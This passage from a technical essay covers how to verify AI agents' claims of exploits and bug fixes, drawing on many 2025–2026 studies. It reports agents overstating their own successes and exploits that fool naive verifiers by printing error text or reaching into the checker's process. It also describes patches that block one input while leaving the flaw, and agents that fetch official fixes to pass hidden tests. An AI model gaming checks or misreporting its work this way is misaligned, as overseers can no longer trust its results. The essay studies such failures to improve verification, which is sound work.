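In most of the runs, the exploit also had to reach a point in the software that an analysis tool had linked to a possible flaw. This requirement helped because an exploit couldn't meet it just by printing a message. In the runs that had it, 33% of the exploits that passed were false, compared with 58% in the runs without it. Even the figure of 65 may be too high, since ordinary use of a program can also reach flawed code without exploiting it.

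A *memory-error detector* produces the signal that confirms an exploit, so the exploit supplies only the input. AddressSanitizer, a widely used detector, adds checks to a program when a developer compiles it. If the program then reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, it stops and prints an error report. This works well as long as the checker verifies that the report came from the program under test.

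CVE-GENIE shows how easily an exploit could fool a verifier. It has an agent write a separate verifier for each exploit, and Ullah and colleagues show two versions of one. The flaw made a Python library fail with a "RecursionError", meaning a function had called itself too many times. The first verifier searched the output for that word, which any exploit could print. After a second agent objected, the new verifier required the error's record to lead back to a file in the library. But it also ran the exploit inside its own process, so the exploit's code still had access to the verifier.

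A real crash can be misleading too. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, reran a published exploit for a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that programs use for encrypted connections. The exploit crashed the vulnerable version, as claimed, but it also crashed the repaired version. It called one of the library's functions with an empty argument, which caused a crash unrelated to the reported flaw. According to a comment in its code, it was there to "simulate" the vulnerability.

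Chen compared vulnerable and repaired versions in 30 cases where an exploit had produced its signal, and in 20 of them the signal appeared in both. All 30 cases came from a single benchmark, so two-thirds is not a general rate. But testing only the vulnerable version would not have revealed this problem, because the crash there was real.

For flaws that leak data, a checker can plant a random secret and ask for it back. *AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this for SQL injection, which lets an attacker change the queries a website sends to its database. Its checker looks for a random string that an exploit can obtain only by reading the database. *Antiproof* (2026) plants the secret in a file. If the claimed flaw lets an attacker write files, *Antiproof* instead gives the claimant the secret and checks whether it turns up in a new file. A lucky guess is practically impossible,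 so the main risk is that the claimant can get the secret another way, for example by opening the file from a command line on the server.

Recovering a secret shows that the attacker got in, but not how. A website may have several SQL injection flaws, and any of them could yield the same string. This ambiguity matters in a benchmark that gives credit for particular flaws, though not if the claim is that an attacker can read the database. Liu and colleagues therefore also compare the web address used in the exploit with the flaw's recorded address. This avoids giving credit for the wrong flaw, but they acknowledge that their checks may miss valid attacks that take another path. RECEIPT's second test had the same ambiguity, so RECEIPT reports detection and recovery separately.

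If a flaw lets an attacker run commands on a server, the exploit can make the server open a connection to a listener that the checker controls. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) runs the agent on one machine and puts the target application and the listeners on another. Network rules stop the agent's machine from reaching the listeners, so any connection must come from the target. Without those rules, the agent could connect to a listener itself, even if the target had no flaw.

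ULYSSES checks eight effects, mostly with planted secrets of this kind. Oke and colleagues also let their agents judge their own exploits on artificial test cases with known answers. Only 42% of the successes claimed by the more elaborate agent design were real, and only 19% of those claimed by a simpler one. They report 100% precision "by construction" for the version with the independent checker. That figure follows from the design rather than from measurement, so the zero-failures bound doesn't apply to it.

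Their checker can't confirm XSS, because an XSS attack can succeed without changing anything the checker can observe on the server. It also establishes less than RECEIPT about who could carry out an attack. In the paper's main example, the exploit logs in with an administrator's account before reading a protected file. The planted secret proves that the file was readable, but someone must still decide whether that application's administrators should be able to read it.

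Some flaws have no standard signal. A *smart contract* is a program on a blockchain that often controls money, and its flaws tend to be mistakes in the rules specific to that contract. Suppose a contract lets anyone take ownership of somebody else's digital token. Nothing crashes and no secret leaks, so the sensible test is to check who owns the token before and after the attack.

*SmartPoC* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) automates this with a language model that reads a report of a flaw, writes an exploit, and chooses which value to compare before and after the attack. If the value changes, a model decides whether the change supports the report.

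Unlike the RECEIPT study, this one lets readers separate the checker's false rejections from failures to build an exploit. SmartPoC confirmed 482 (85%) of 567 known flaws from two collections. It had produced 489 working exploits before the final comparison, so the comparison wrongly rejected only seven. Almost all of the missed flaws were ones for which SmartPoC never built a working exploit, and a few of those were errors in the collections rather than real flaws.

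The researchers also repaired 239 of the contracts and resubmitted the old reports, which were now false. SmartPoC wrongly confirmed two of them, a false acceptance rate of just under 1%.

SmartPoC did much worse on 545 reports from six automatic analysers about recently published contracts. It confirmed 236 of them. Two experts reviewed a sample and found that 75% of the confirmations and 97% of the rejections were correct. If those shares hold for all 545, about 359 reports were untrue and SmartPoC confirmed about 58 of those, a false acceptance rate of roughly 16%, which is many times the rate on the repaired contracts.

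Part of the difference comes from the quality of the reports. One analyser writes extremely short ones, and the language model had misinterpreted the report in 14 of the 20 false confirmations that the experts found for that tool. Running the exploit can't correct this kind of mistake, because even accurate values from before and after the attack are then evidence for a different claim from the one in the report.

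## Having a second agent rerun the evidence

Some bugs have no standard success signal. One Firefox bug, for example, only made the browser slow. Firefox compiles frequently used JavaScript into fast machine code, but when a script negated a large number stored as text, that code always failed and the browser fell back on a slower method. Nothing crashed, and every result was correct. The PoC that exposed the bug timed 200,000 negations of a large number, which took 165 milliseconds, and 200,000 of a small one, which took 5.

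*AnyPoC*, which confirmed this bug, has a language model read each report and decide what would prove it. A checker like RECEIPT couldn't have confirmed the bug because it looks for the same signal in every submission.

### How AnyPoC divides the work

AnyPoC passes each bug report through up to three agents. The *analyser* reads the program's code and looks for mistakes in the report's reasoning. For example, one report claimed that Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, called a function from the Rust programming language in a forbidden way. The analyser found the call, compared two versions of the Rust documentation, and rejected the report because the rule had changed.

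The *generator* then writes a PoC and tries to trigger the bug. Once it judges that it has succeeded, AnyPoC sends it a second prompt to run the finished PoC again and save the output, because generators sometimes stopped without having run their PoC properly. The generator may give up at any point, in which case AnyPoC discards the report.

The *checker* receives the report, the PoC and the saved output, but not the generator's reasoning. It names the signal it expects, then reruns the PoC in a fresh workspace. It is instructed to trust its own results over anything the generator saved. In one case, the reported bug was that a program cut 64-bit numbers down to 32 bits. The checker decided that a real bug would set off a particular error detector. It ran the PoC under several settings, never saw the error, and rejected the PoC.

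The checker also has to decide whether a real user or attacker could plausibly trigger the bug, which a rerun can't show. AnyPoC generally leaves the claimant much more freedom than RECEIPT does. The PoC can be almost any program, and nobody sets the attacker's permissions or the expected output before the claimant starts.

An agent that chooses its own criterion can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests how well agents write checkers for other agents' work. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker whose list of permitted actions omitted a harmless lookup of past disputes. The checker rejected all nine correct solutions it received because each included that lookup. Astra had tested the checker, but never on a complete correct solution.

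### The test on 192 reports

The AnyPoC researchers collected 96 true and 96 false bug reports about seven large programs, including Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. A bug-finding agent wrote half of each group, and people wrote the other half. For every report, each system had to produce a PoC or say that it couldn't. The researchers judged all the PoCs by hand.

| System | True reports with a valid PoC: machine-written | True reports with a valid PoC: human-written | False reports rejected: machine-written | False reports rejected: human-written |
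|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 26 of 48 | 17 of 48 | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| AnyPoC with Claude | 38 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 42 of 48 | 40 of 48 |
| Codex | 23 of 48 | 24 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 8 of 48 |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 35 of 48 | 26 of 48 | 45 of 48 | 47 of 48 |

Plain Claude Code rejected 4% of the false reports, and plain Codex rejected 15%. The AnyPoC variants, which use the same models, rejected 85% and 96%, respectively. Many of the plain agents' proofs of concept were toy programs that imitated the software without using its real code.

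AnyPoC costs about twice as much per report as plain Claude Code, so the paper also compares it with two runs of Claude Code on each report, which cost $4.67 against AnyPoC's $5.02. At least one of the two runs produced a valid PoC for 56 reports, almost as many as AnyPoC's 62. But the two runs left 132 reports with only invalid PoCs, against 20 for AnyPoC. A user would have had to check 366 PoCs from the two runs, fewer than a quarter of them valid, compared with 82 from AnyPoC, about three-quarters of them valid. At similar cost, AnyPoC's main advantage is that it discards bad PoCs.

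The machine-written false reports are a flawed test. The researchers drew them from reports that AnyPoC had already rejected in an earlier bug-finding campaign, so the sample could not include any false report that had fooled AnyPoC. The human-written false reports are a fairer test because the programs' own developers had rejected them. Still, the rejection rates differed little between the two sets. The Claude variant rejected 42 of 48 machine-written reports and 40 of 48 human-written ones, and the Codex variant rejected 45 and 47.

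The gap is larger for the true reports. Both variants did much better on the machine-written reports, perhaps because people had recognised many of those as true only after AnyPoC confirmed them. On the human-written reports, the variants produced valid PoCs for only 24 and 26 of 48. A developer who looked only at what AnyPoC passed on would have missed around half of the real bugs in that group.

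### Most rejections happened before the rerun

An earlier version of *AnyPoC* breaks down the rejections by agent. In that test, the Claude variant received 96 false, machine-written reports. The analyser rejected 12, the generator gave up on 57, and the checker rejected 15. AnyPoC accepted the remaining 12.

Most of the improvement over plain Claude Code therefore came from the generator reporting failure more often. Plain Claude Code used the same model and could also report failure, but it rarely did. The breakdown doesn't show why they differed. The generator starts from the analyser's summary, and it has to rerun its PoC and save the output. Either of these could make a failure harder to overlook.

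Counting rejections also doesn't show what would happen without one of the agents. The generator might have caught some of the 12 reports that the analyser rejected. Without the checker, and with nothing else changed, AnyPoC would have accepted 27 false reports instead of 12. The only part the researchers removed was the knowledge base, where AnyPoC stores notes on each program's tools for later use. Without it, the number of valid PoCs for 48 true reports fell from 39 to 36.

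### What the base rate does to precision

Half of the reports in the test were true. In the bug-finding campaign, the agent wrote about 2,700 reports, which yielded 121 real bugs, or 4.5%. As noted earlier, a checker's precision falls when most of the claims it receives are untrue. If π is the share of reports that are true, s is the share of true reports that the checker accepts, and f is the share of false reports that it accepts, then

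precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

On the human-written reports, the Claude variant has s = 24/48 and f = 8/48, so its precision is about 12% when π = 4.5%. The Codex variant has s = 26/48 and f = 1/48, so its precision is about 55%. The next table applies the same calculation to a batch of 2,700 reports.

| System | Real bugs passed on | False reports passed on | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 2,418 | 2% |
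| Codex | 61 | 2,149 | 3% |
| AnyPoC with Claude | 61 | 430 | 12% |
| AnyPoC with Codex | 66 | 54 | 55% |

These figures are illustrative, not measured in the campaign, because they combine error rates on human-written reports with the yield from machine-written ones. The 55% is especially uncertain because it depends on a single false acceptance. With two, it would have been 38%, and with none, 100%. The 4.5% is also probably too low, because the campaign must have missed some real bugs. If it missed half, the true share would be about 9%, and the two variants' precision would rise to 23% and 72%.

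Even so, the table shows roughly how much work is left for people. Someone using the Claude variant would read about 490 reports to find 61 bugs, and someone using the Codex variant would read about 120 to find 66. Either is far less work than reading 2,700, but neither variant is accurate enough for its output to go straight to developers. In the actual campaign, three of the researchers did the remaining triage. By the time of the paper, developers had confirmed 108 of the 121 bugs, fixed 92, and added 46 of the PoCs to their own test suites.

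A better bug finder would raise precision without any change to the checker. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, search 20 smaller software projects for bugs. A panel of other agents then tried to write PoCs for a sample of the findings and judged 85% of the sample valid. If 85% of reports were true, the same error rates would give the two AnyPoC variants precisions of 94% and 99%.

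The 85% figure comes from agents that write PoCs, so it could contain the errors at issue here. To check for this, the researchers graded 180 of the findings themselves. They agreed with the panel 93% of the time, excluding inconclusive cases.

A PoC can show that a bug exists, but people still have to decide whether it is worth a developer's time. At most 8.1% of any model's findings matched a bug that the projects' maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Some of the others will get fixed later, but Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid ones would remain unfixed for at least ten years.

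### When two checkers are independent

AnyPoC's checker accepted 12 of the 27 false reports that reached it in the earlier test, which is a poor record. These were probably the hardest cases, though, because an analyser and a generator running the same model had already let them through, and copies of the same model may well accept the same false reports.

Suppose that each of two checkers accepts a false report with probability e. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability e². In practice the errors may be correlated. Let r be the correlation, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the checkers always err together. Then

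P(both wrong) = e² + r·e·(1 − e)

The second term is the covariance of the two errors, which is the extra probability that they happen together. With e = 5% and r = 0.3, both checkers are wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.25% if their errors were independent. The second checker therefore accepts about a third of the false reports that the first accepted, instead of one in twenty.

Correlation matters even more for accurate checkers. If e is 1% and r is still 0.3, both are wrong 0.31% of the time, which is 31 times the rate for independent errors.

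The classic evidence that separate workers make the same mistakes is a 1986 experiment. Engineers had proposed running several separately written versions of a critical program and taking a majority vote, assuming the versions would rarely fail together. To test that assumption, Knight and Leveson (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*) had 27 students at two universities write the same program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and the researchers then ran them all on a million more.

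The programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But in 1,255 of the tests, at least two programs failed on the same input. Given how often each program failed, this would have happened in only about 126 tests if the failures had been independent. Some of the shared mistakes were fairly subtle. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. The specification was clear on this, so a better one wouldn't have helped.

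Some supporters of the voting method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Forty years after the experiment, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated it in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, with AI agents in place of the students. They used models from several companies and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake of using the circle through three points where the task needed the smallest circle containing them. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs.

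Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each possible group of three programs. But more than half of the original average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, which the other two members of a group could usually outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because at least two of their members made the same mistake. A second checker can therefore help catch errors peculiar to the first, but it can be useless when both share a misunderstanding. The same concern applies when two programs check the same mathematical proof.

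### Does a different model help?

Recent studies of panels of language-model judges report average values of r from about 0.2, for small open models, to about 0.6, for some of the strongest. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. On the main set of 1,000 questions, their errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The correction that Kaur applied to related test cases also works for related judges. It gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the nine judges together carried roughly as much information as two independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

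Stronger models may be less independent as checkers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones tended to share more of their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, the formula for two checkers gives almost the same figure, 7.4.

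These judges read only text, like the transcript-reading judges that Advani tested. An agent that reruns a PoC also sees what the program does, which should correct some errors that two readers would share. The correlation between two agents that rerun the evidence could therefore be lower, but these studies didn't measure it.

Both AnyPoC variants in the 192-report test used the same model for all three agents, so an obvious change would be to give the checker a different one. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had open models check each other's answers to mathematics, logic and knowledge questions. Checking worked best when the two models came from different families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

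*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in programs. Across 224 problems, majority voting achieved about 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the programs.

However, Hossain and colleagues found almost no benefit from pairing models from different companies. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between different Gemini models. It fell to 0.07 only when they paired a leading model with a small open one.

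Using a small model to check a leading one is barely safer than using a second leading model from a different company. The small models were wrong about 34% of the time on average, compared with 11% for the leading ones. With these averages, the general form of the formula, which allows for two different error rates, gives about a 4.8% chance that both models in a mixed pair are wrong, compared with about 5.3% for two leading models from different companies. The small model would also wrongly reject many true claims, so a second checker has to be accurate as well as different from the first.

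### When the target itself misleads

Even independent checkers can make the same error if they rely on the same misleading evidence. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how agents cope with such evidence when testing a website for security flaws. They put a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the agents and a deliberately vulnerable online shop. The shop carried out every request as normal, but the proxy altered some of the shop's replies before the agents saw them.

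In 450 runs, five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, looked for three flaws. Half of the runs had altered replies, and each was matched with a run that had the real replies. A flaw counted as confirmed if the agent obtained the evidence for it, reported it, and its recorded actions supported the report.

| Flaw | What the altered reply showed | How often the proxy altered it | Confirmed with real replies | Confirmed with altered replies |
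|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A failed login or an empty search | Every time | 44% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | The agent's own basket, empty | The first two times | 45% | 40% |
| Password data inside a login token | A token without the password data | Once | 84% | 59% |

In the SQL injection runs, the agents took a median of 14 more actions after the first altered reply than in the matching runs. In 19 of the 75 runs, they also tried another kind of attack, another part of the site or a separate cross-check, but none of these recovered the proof. Doubling the time limit didn't help either. In 18 further pairs of runs with the longer limit, the agents confirmed a flaw in the product search in 15 of the runs with real replies and in none of those with altered ones.

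An agent could still have obtained proof by writing part of its attack in a different character encoding, but none did. The proxy would have missed the encoded part, the shop would have decoded it, and the real reply would have come through.

Repeating a request was more useful for the other two flaws because the deception eventually stopped. The third attempt to read the other customer's basket returned the real one, and a second login returned a complete token. Since the researchers chose how often to alter each reply, the differences in the table may reflect that choice more than the type of flaw.

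All of these errors are failures to confirm a real flaw. The study didn't test replies that make a safe site look vulnerable, which would be a more direct test of false acceptance. In either case, a second agent that reran the first one's attack through the same proxy would get the same altered reply, whichever model it used. The shop had accepted the login, so someone with access to its records could have confirmed the flaw without sending another request.

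## Testing a bug fix by repeating the failure

An agent that claims to have fixed a bug can support the claim by providing the input that exposed the bug. A checker runs that input on the old program, which should fail, and then on the patched program, which should not. The checker also reruns the tests that the old program passed, because a patch can stop one failure and cause another.

SWE-bench, a widely used set of programming tasks, grades agents automatically in this way. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the agent receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before a real fix. The grader applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests. The *Fail-to-Pass* tests fail on the old code and must pass on the patched code, and the *Pass-to-Pass* tests must pass on both.

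Even when everyone already believes the bug is there, running the test on the old code checks whether the test can detect it. If the test passes on the old code too, a pass on the patched code is no evidence of a fix. The OpenSSL exploit that Chen reran had the opposite fault, because as a test it would have failed even with the official fix applied.

### Four patches that pass the same tests

Meta introduces AutoPatchBench, its benchmark for repairing security flaws, with a C function that copies text into a space of eight bytes. C adds one byte to mark the end of a text, so seven letters fit, and a longer text overwrites the memory next to it. Suppose that someone reports this flaw with a text of 20 letters, and that the project has one existing test, which uses the text "hi". Here is the function without a patch and with each of four possible patches:

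| Patch | 20 letters (bug report) | "hi" (existing test) | 12 letters | "hello" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Overflows | Works | Overflows | Works |
| Refuse 20 or more letters | Refused | Works | Overflows | Works |
| Refuse 3 or more letters | Refused | Works | Refused | Refused |
| Refuse 8 or more letters | Refused | Works | Refused | Works |
| Keep only the first 7 letters | Shortened | Works | Shortened | Works |

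All four patches pass because the standard procedure uses only the 20-letter text and "hi". The patch that rejects texts of 20 or more letters blocks the reported input but leaves the defect, which the 12-letter text still triggers. The patch that rejects texts of three or more letters removes the defect, but it also removes most of the function's usefulness.

Running the function once on the 20-letter text shows that the reported bug exists. The more general claim that the bug is fixed means that no text overflows the space and that the function still handles every text it should. This function is small enough that a reader can confirm the last two patches for every length by reasoning about the code. For larger programs, a formal proof can do the same.

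The last two patches also handle a 12-letter text differently. Whether the function should refuse a long text or shorten it depends on what the function is for, and a test that requires one behavior will fail a patch that does the other.

### Whether 26% or 86% of patches work

A public dispute over AI-written security patches is largely about the difference between blocking an input and fixing a bug. It began in August 2026, when Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet reported in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (FLAWED) that two leading models usually failed to repair complex flaws properly. The study came from the password-manager company 1Password and covered six recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. The official fix for each flaw involved several files, functions or code paths.

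ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per flaw, 20 for each combination of nine prompts and three ways of working. The three ways of working were a single attempt, revision with the help of a validator, and free exploration. Some prompts deliberately contained wrong information about the cause of the flaw or how to fix it, as a developer's instructions might. The researchers removed 400 of the 6,480 patches because the model seemed to have looked for the official fix, and scored the other 6,080.

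Of the scored patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw without harming the program's other behaviour. Another 20.1% fixed it but wrongly changed other behaviour, for instance by rejecting valid inputs. The remaining 53.9% left the flaw in place, added a new vulnerability, or did both.

More than a third of the nominal fixes were fragile because they tried to block the route to the dangerous code instead of removing it, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Fewer than 31% of all patches fixed the flaw robustly, even counting those that changed the software's behaviour. One of the flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, which passed user input to an evaluator that could execute code. Both models often wrote patches that altered certain characters in the input first. This may stop the malicious text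 in the proof of concept, but not an attack written differently. The correct repair was to use a restricted evaluator.

On 15 September the security firm Trail of Bits replied with *1Password's AI patching benchmark is misleading*. According to Wheeler's summary in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, the firm objected that some prompts included instructions to apply the wrong fix, that others prohibited testing, and that the models ran only at their default reasoning settings. Excluding patches that appeared to use the official fix, the reviewers found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the supplied exploit.

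The 60-point gap between 26% and 86% comes partly from different denominators. The 3,067 patches are about half of the number that Mierczuk and colleagues scored, and the other half may have been worse. But FLAWED rated only about 1,581 patches as clean fixes (26.0% of 6,080). Assuming that the 3,067 patches were among those 6,080, even if they included every clean fix, the clean share would be

1,581 / 3,067 ≈ 52%

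Different denominators can therefore explain at most about 26 of the 60 points, and only if none of the excluded patches was a clean fix. If FLAWED's scores are accurate, at least 34 points come from different definitions of success. Trail of Bits counted patches that stopped one exploit, while FLAWED required a patch to close every known way of exploiting the flaw and leave the program's behaviour intact. Dropping only the behaviour requirement would raise FLAWED's figure to 46.1%. The two results don't really conflict, because according to Wheeler, the Trail of Bits review also acknowledges that blocking an exploit is not a full repair.

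How much the bad prompts mattered is less clear, because two sources give different figures. 1Password puts the share of clean fixes at 31% when the model received only carefully checked guidance and 15% when the guidance was wrong, which suggests removing the misleading prompts would have helped only a little. A hostile blog post, flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, gives FLAWED's figures as 65.0% with correct guidance and 15.2% with wrong guidance.

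The scores are also doubtful. ChatGPT and Claude graded their own patches and each other's, and according to flyingpenguin's account of the paper, these grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, the graders treated the official fix as the correct answer, but it contained a bug that the kernel's developers corrected in their next change. The models reproduced this bug in 248 patches, and the graders noticed it in 24 of them. The graders also passed many Chrome patches that had only moved the flaw to another part of the code. Both errors made the patches look better than they were, so correcting them would widen the gap with the 86%. The post accuses 1Password of disinformation, but the evidence of bad grading comes from the researchers' own paper.

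1Password has since acknowledged that its constraints may have limited what the models could achieve. It defends the constraints as plausible because a developer may have a limited budget or be wrong about the cause of a bug. It has released all 6,480 patches and says the next question is whether stronger verification would change the results. When 1Password asked for feedback, Anthropic recommended checking patches by running them and keeping human experts as the final reviewers.

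Both sides of the dispute had ties to Trail of Bits. Hussain (2026), in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, notes that Trail of Bits was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a patching project that FLAWED criticised, and had also employed FLAWED's authors. Hussain used to work there too, but is highly critical of the study and faults it for overlooking earlier research such as AutoPatchBench.

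### Tests that accept too much or too little

SWE-bench's graders run many tests instead of a single exploit, but they still accept patches that a project's own developers would reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the automatic grader. The maintainers didn't know who or what had written each patch.

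The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by this figure to account for the maintainers' inconsistency. After the adjustment, roughly half of the agents' test-passing patches would still not have been merged.

Some of the rejected half may still have fixed the bug, because the maintainers rejected some patches for verbose or badly styled code, and others for breaking something else or not solving the problem. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the proportion may well be different now.

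METR found that the grader rarely rejected valid patches. When maintainers reviewed 31 rejected patches covering 27 problems, they found a valid patch for only one problem. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which people had already screened for tests that reject valid fixes.

Other benchmarks have more trouble with false rejections. CVE-Bench's *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* was corrected in May 2026 after its author found five security tests that rejected valid alternative fixes. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by three to seven percentage points.

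OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and found both tests that accept too much and tests that accept too little. OpenAI used a program to flag 286 suspicious tasks, then had agents and researchers investigate them. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agent-assisted review judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the 731), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%).

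Some broken tasks reject good work because their tests demand a particular implementation that the instructions never mention, or because the instructions omit or contradict what the tests require. Other tasks accept bad work because their tests barely cover the requested feature. The engineers found this weak coverage to be the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. According to OpenAI, the overly strict tests arise because developers write tests alongside a fix to check that specific fix, and may never consider how somebody else would solve the same problem.

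Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27% to 34% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 66% to 73%, so at least 8 to 14 points of the best score must come from broken tasks. Some of those points could come from incomplete solutions that passed weak tests. Others could come from complete solutions where the model happened to satisfy an unstated requirement or had memorized the official fix.

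Both versions are poor measures of leading models. Epoch AI once estimated that only 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified tasks were flawed, but OpenAI has since concluded that the benchmark gives no meaningful signal about software skill, because its design has problems and models have seen its answers. OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation after its audit.

### Testing more than the reported input

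The check is stronger if it uses tests that the agent hasn't seen. Researchers at Northwestern University did this for 112 security bugs in 84 projects, as Pogorelec reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026). They collected the tests that each project's maintainers had added with the real fix, and ran them on the agents' patches. Patches from the newest Claude model they tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' tests only about 61% of the time. About a third of the patches that stopped the crash therefore failed the maintainers' tests.

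In an example from PHP, one patch corrects the faulty logic. Another reports an error whenever the inputs look unusual, which stops the crash but breaks calls that PHP should handle. Both pass PHP's existing tests, and only the maintainers' new test distinguishes them.

Hidden tests need protection from agents that look up the official fix. One agent with web access fetched it within its first four tool calls. Another found a configuration file that pointed to the correct patch and copied the patch exactly. Hidden tests can also fail for reasons unrelated to the fix. One agent wrote a correct fix, but the grader marked it wrong because a test the agent had written clashed with the maintainers' test file.

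Maintainers usually write only a few tests for each fix, so a patch can pass them and still fail on related inputs. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into a single list. For one kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments separate. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the list and read from the wrong place in memory.

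The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, to test whether the first argument is a list. This stops the reported crash, but other parts of mruby read arguments in the same way without the check, so a slightly different assignment still causes the error. And if the first argument happens to be a list, the check passes, and mruby treats that list as the full set of arguments and computes a wrong answer without crashing.

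Variant inputs can expose the remaining crash. Finding the wrong answer requires an input that doesn't crash the program and some way of knowing the right answer. Shen and colleagues generated both kinds of input by *fuzzing*, running a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs. Ten minutes of fuzzing that started from the original proof of concept and followed its path through the program produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, while ten minutes of ordinary fuzzing added a median of four.

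A patch passes PatchBench if none of the crashing inputs triggers a memory error any longer, and if the program behaves normally on harmless ones. To define normal behaviour, the researchers prepared a reference patch for each flaw by hand. The agent's version must give the same output as the reference version and pass every project test that the reference passes. These are some of the results on 213 flaws:

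| Agent and model | Original crash stopped | All crashing inputs stopped | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The percentages in each row describe the same set of patches, unlike the two headline figures in the FLAWED dispute, so the whole drop comes from holding the patches to stricter requirements. Across all 11 agents, rerunning the original crash alone overstated the share of flaws repaired by a factor of 1.83. It also ranked the agents wrongly. GPT-5 stopped far more of the original crashes than Gemini 3.5 Flash but repaired slightly fewer flaws.

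Codex produced 81 patches that stopped the original crash but failed another check. In 41 of them, it had added a narrow safeguard near the crash, much like the agent's check in mruby. Some agents did worse damage. Buttercup, a system that security specialists built for a US government competition, produced a patch for an overflow in a network-analysis program that deleted the whole block of code for extracting information from encrypted connections.

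Shen and colleagues chose only bugs whose proper fix lay outside the functions listed in the crash report. Shallow patches are more likely to fail on these bugs, so the drop would probably be smaller for ordinary ones. But such bugs made up 92 of the 300 in an earlier benchmark, so they are not rare.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* reports that on 63 flaws from the same competition, the share of patches that were actually correct rose from about 62% for a 2025 agent to about 80% for the best agents in early 2026.

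### What a reference patch can and can't show

Comparing outputs with a reference patch catches mistakes that the other checks miss. When Shen and colleagues left this comparison out, the agents' scores rose by 8.1 percentage points on average. The researchers examined the 18 Codex patches that only this comparison had rejected and found that all were wrong.

AutoPatchBench had earlier used a stricter comparison. It used a debugger to pause the patched program and the official repaired version at the same point, then compared internal values such as function arguments and local variables. Shen and colleagues object that this may reject good patches, because two programs can reach the same result with different intermediate values.

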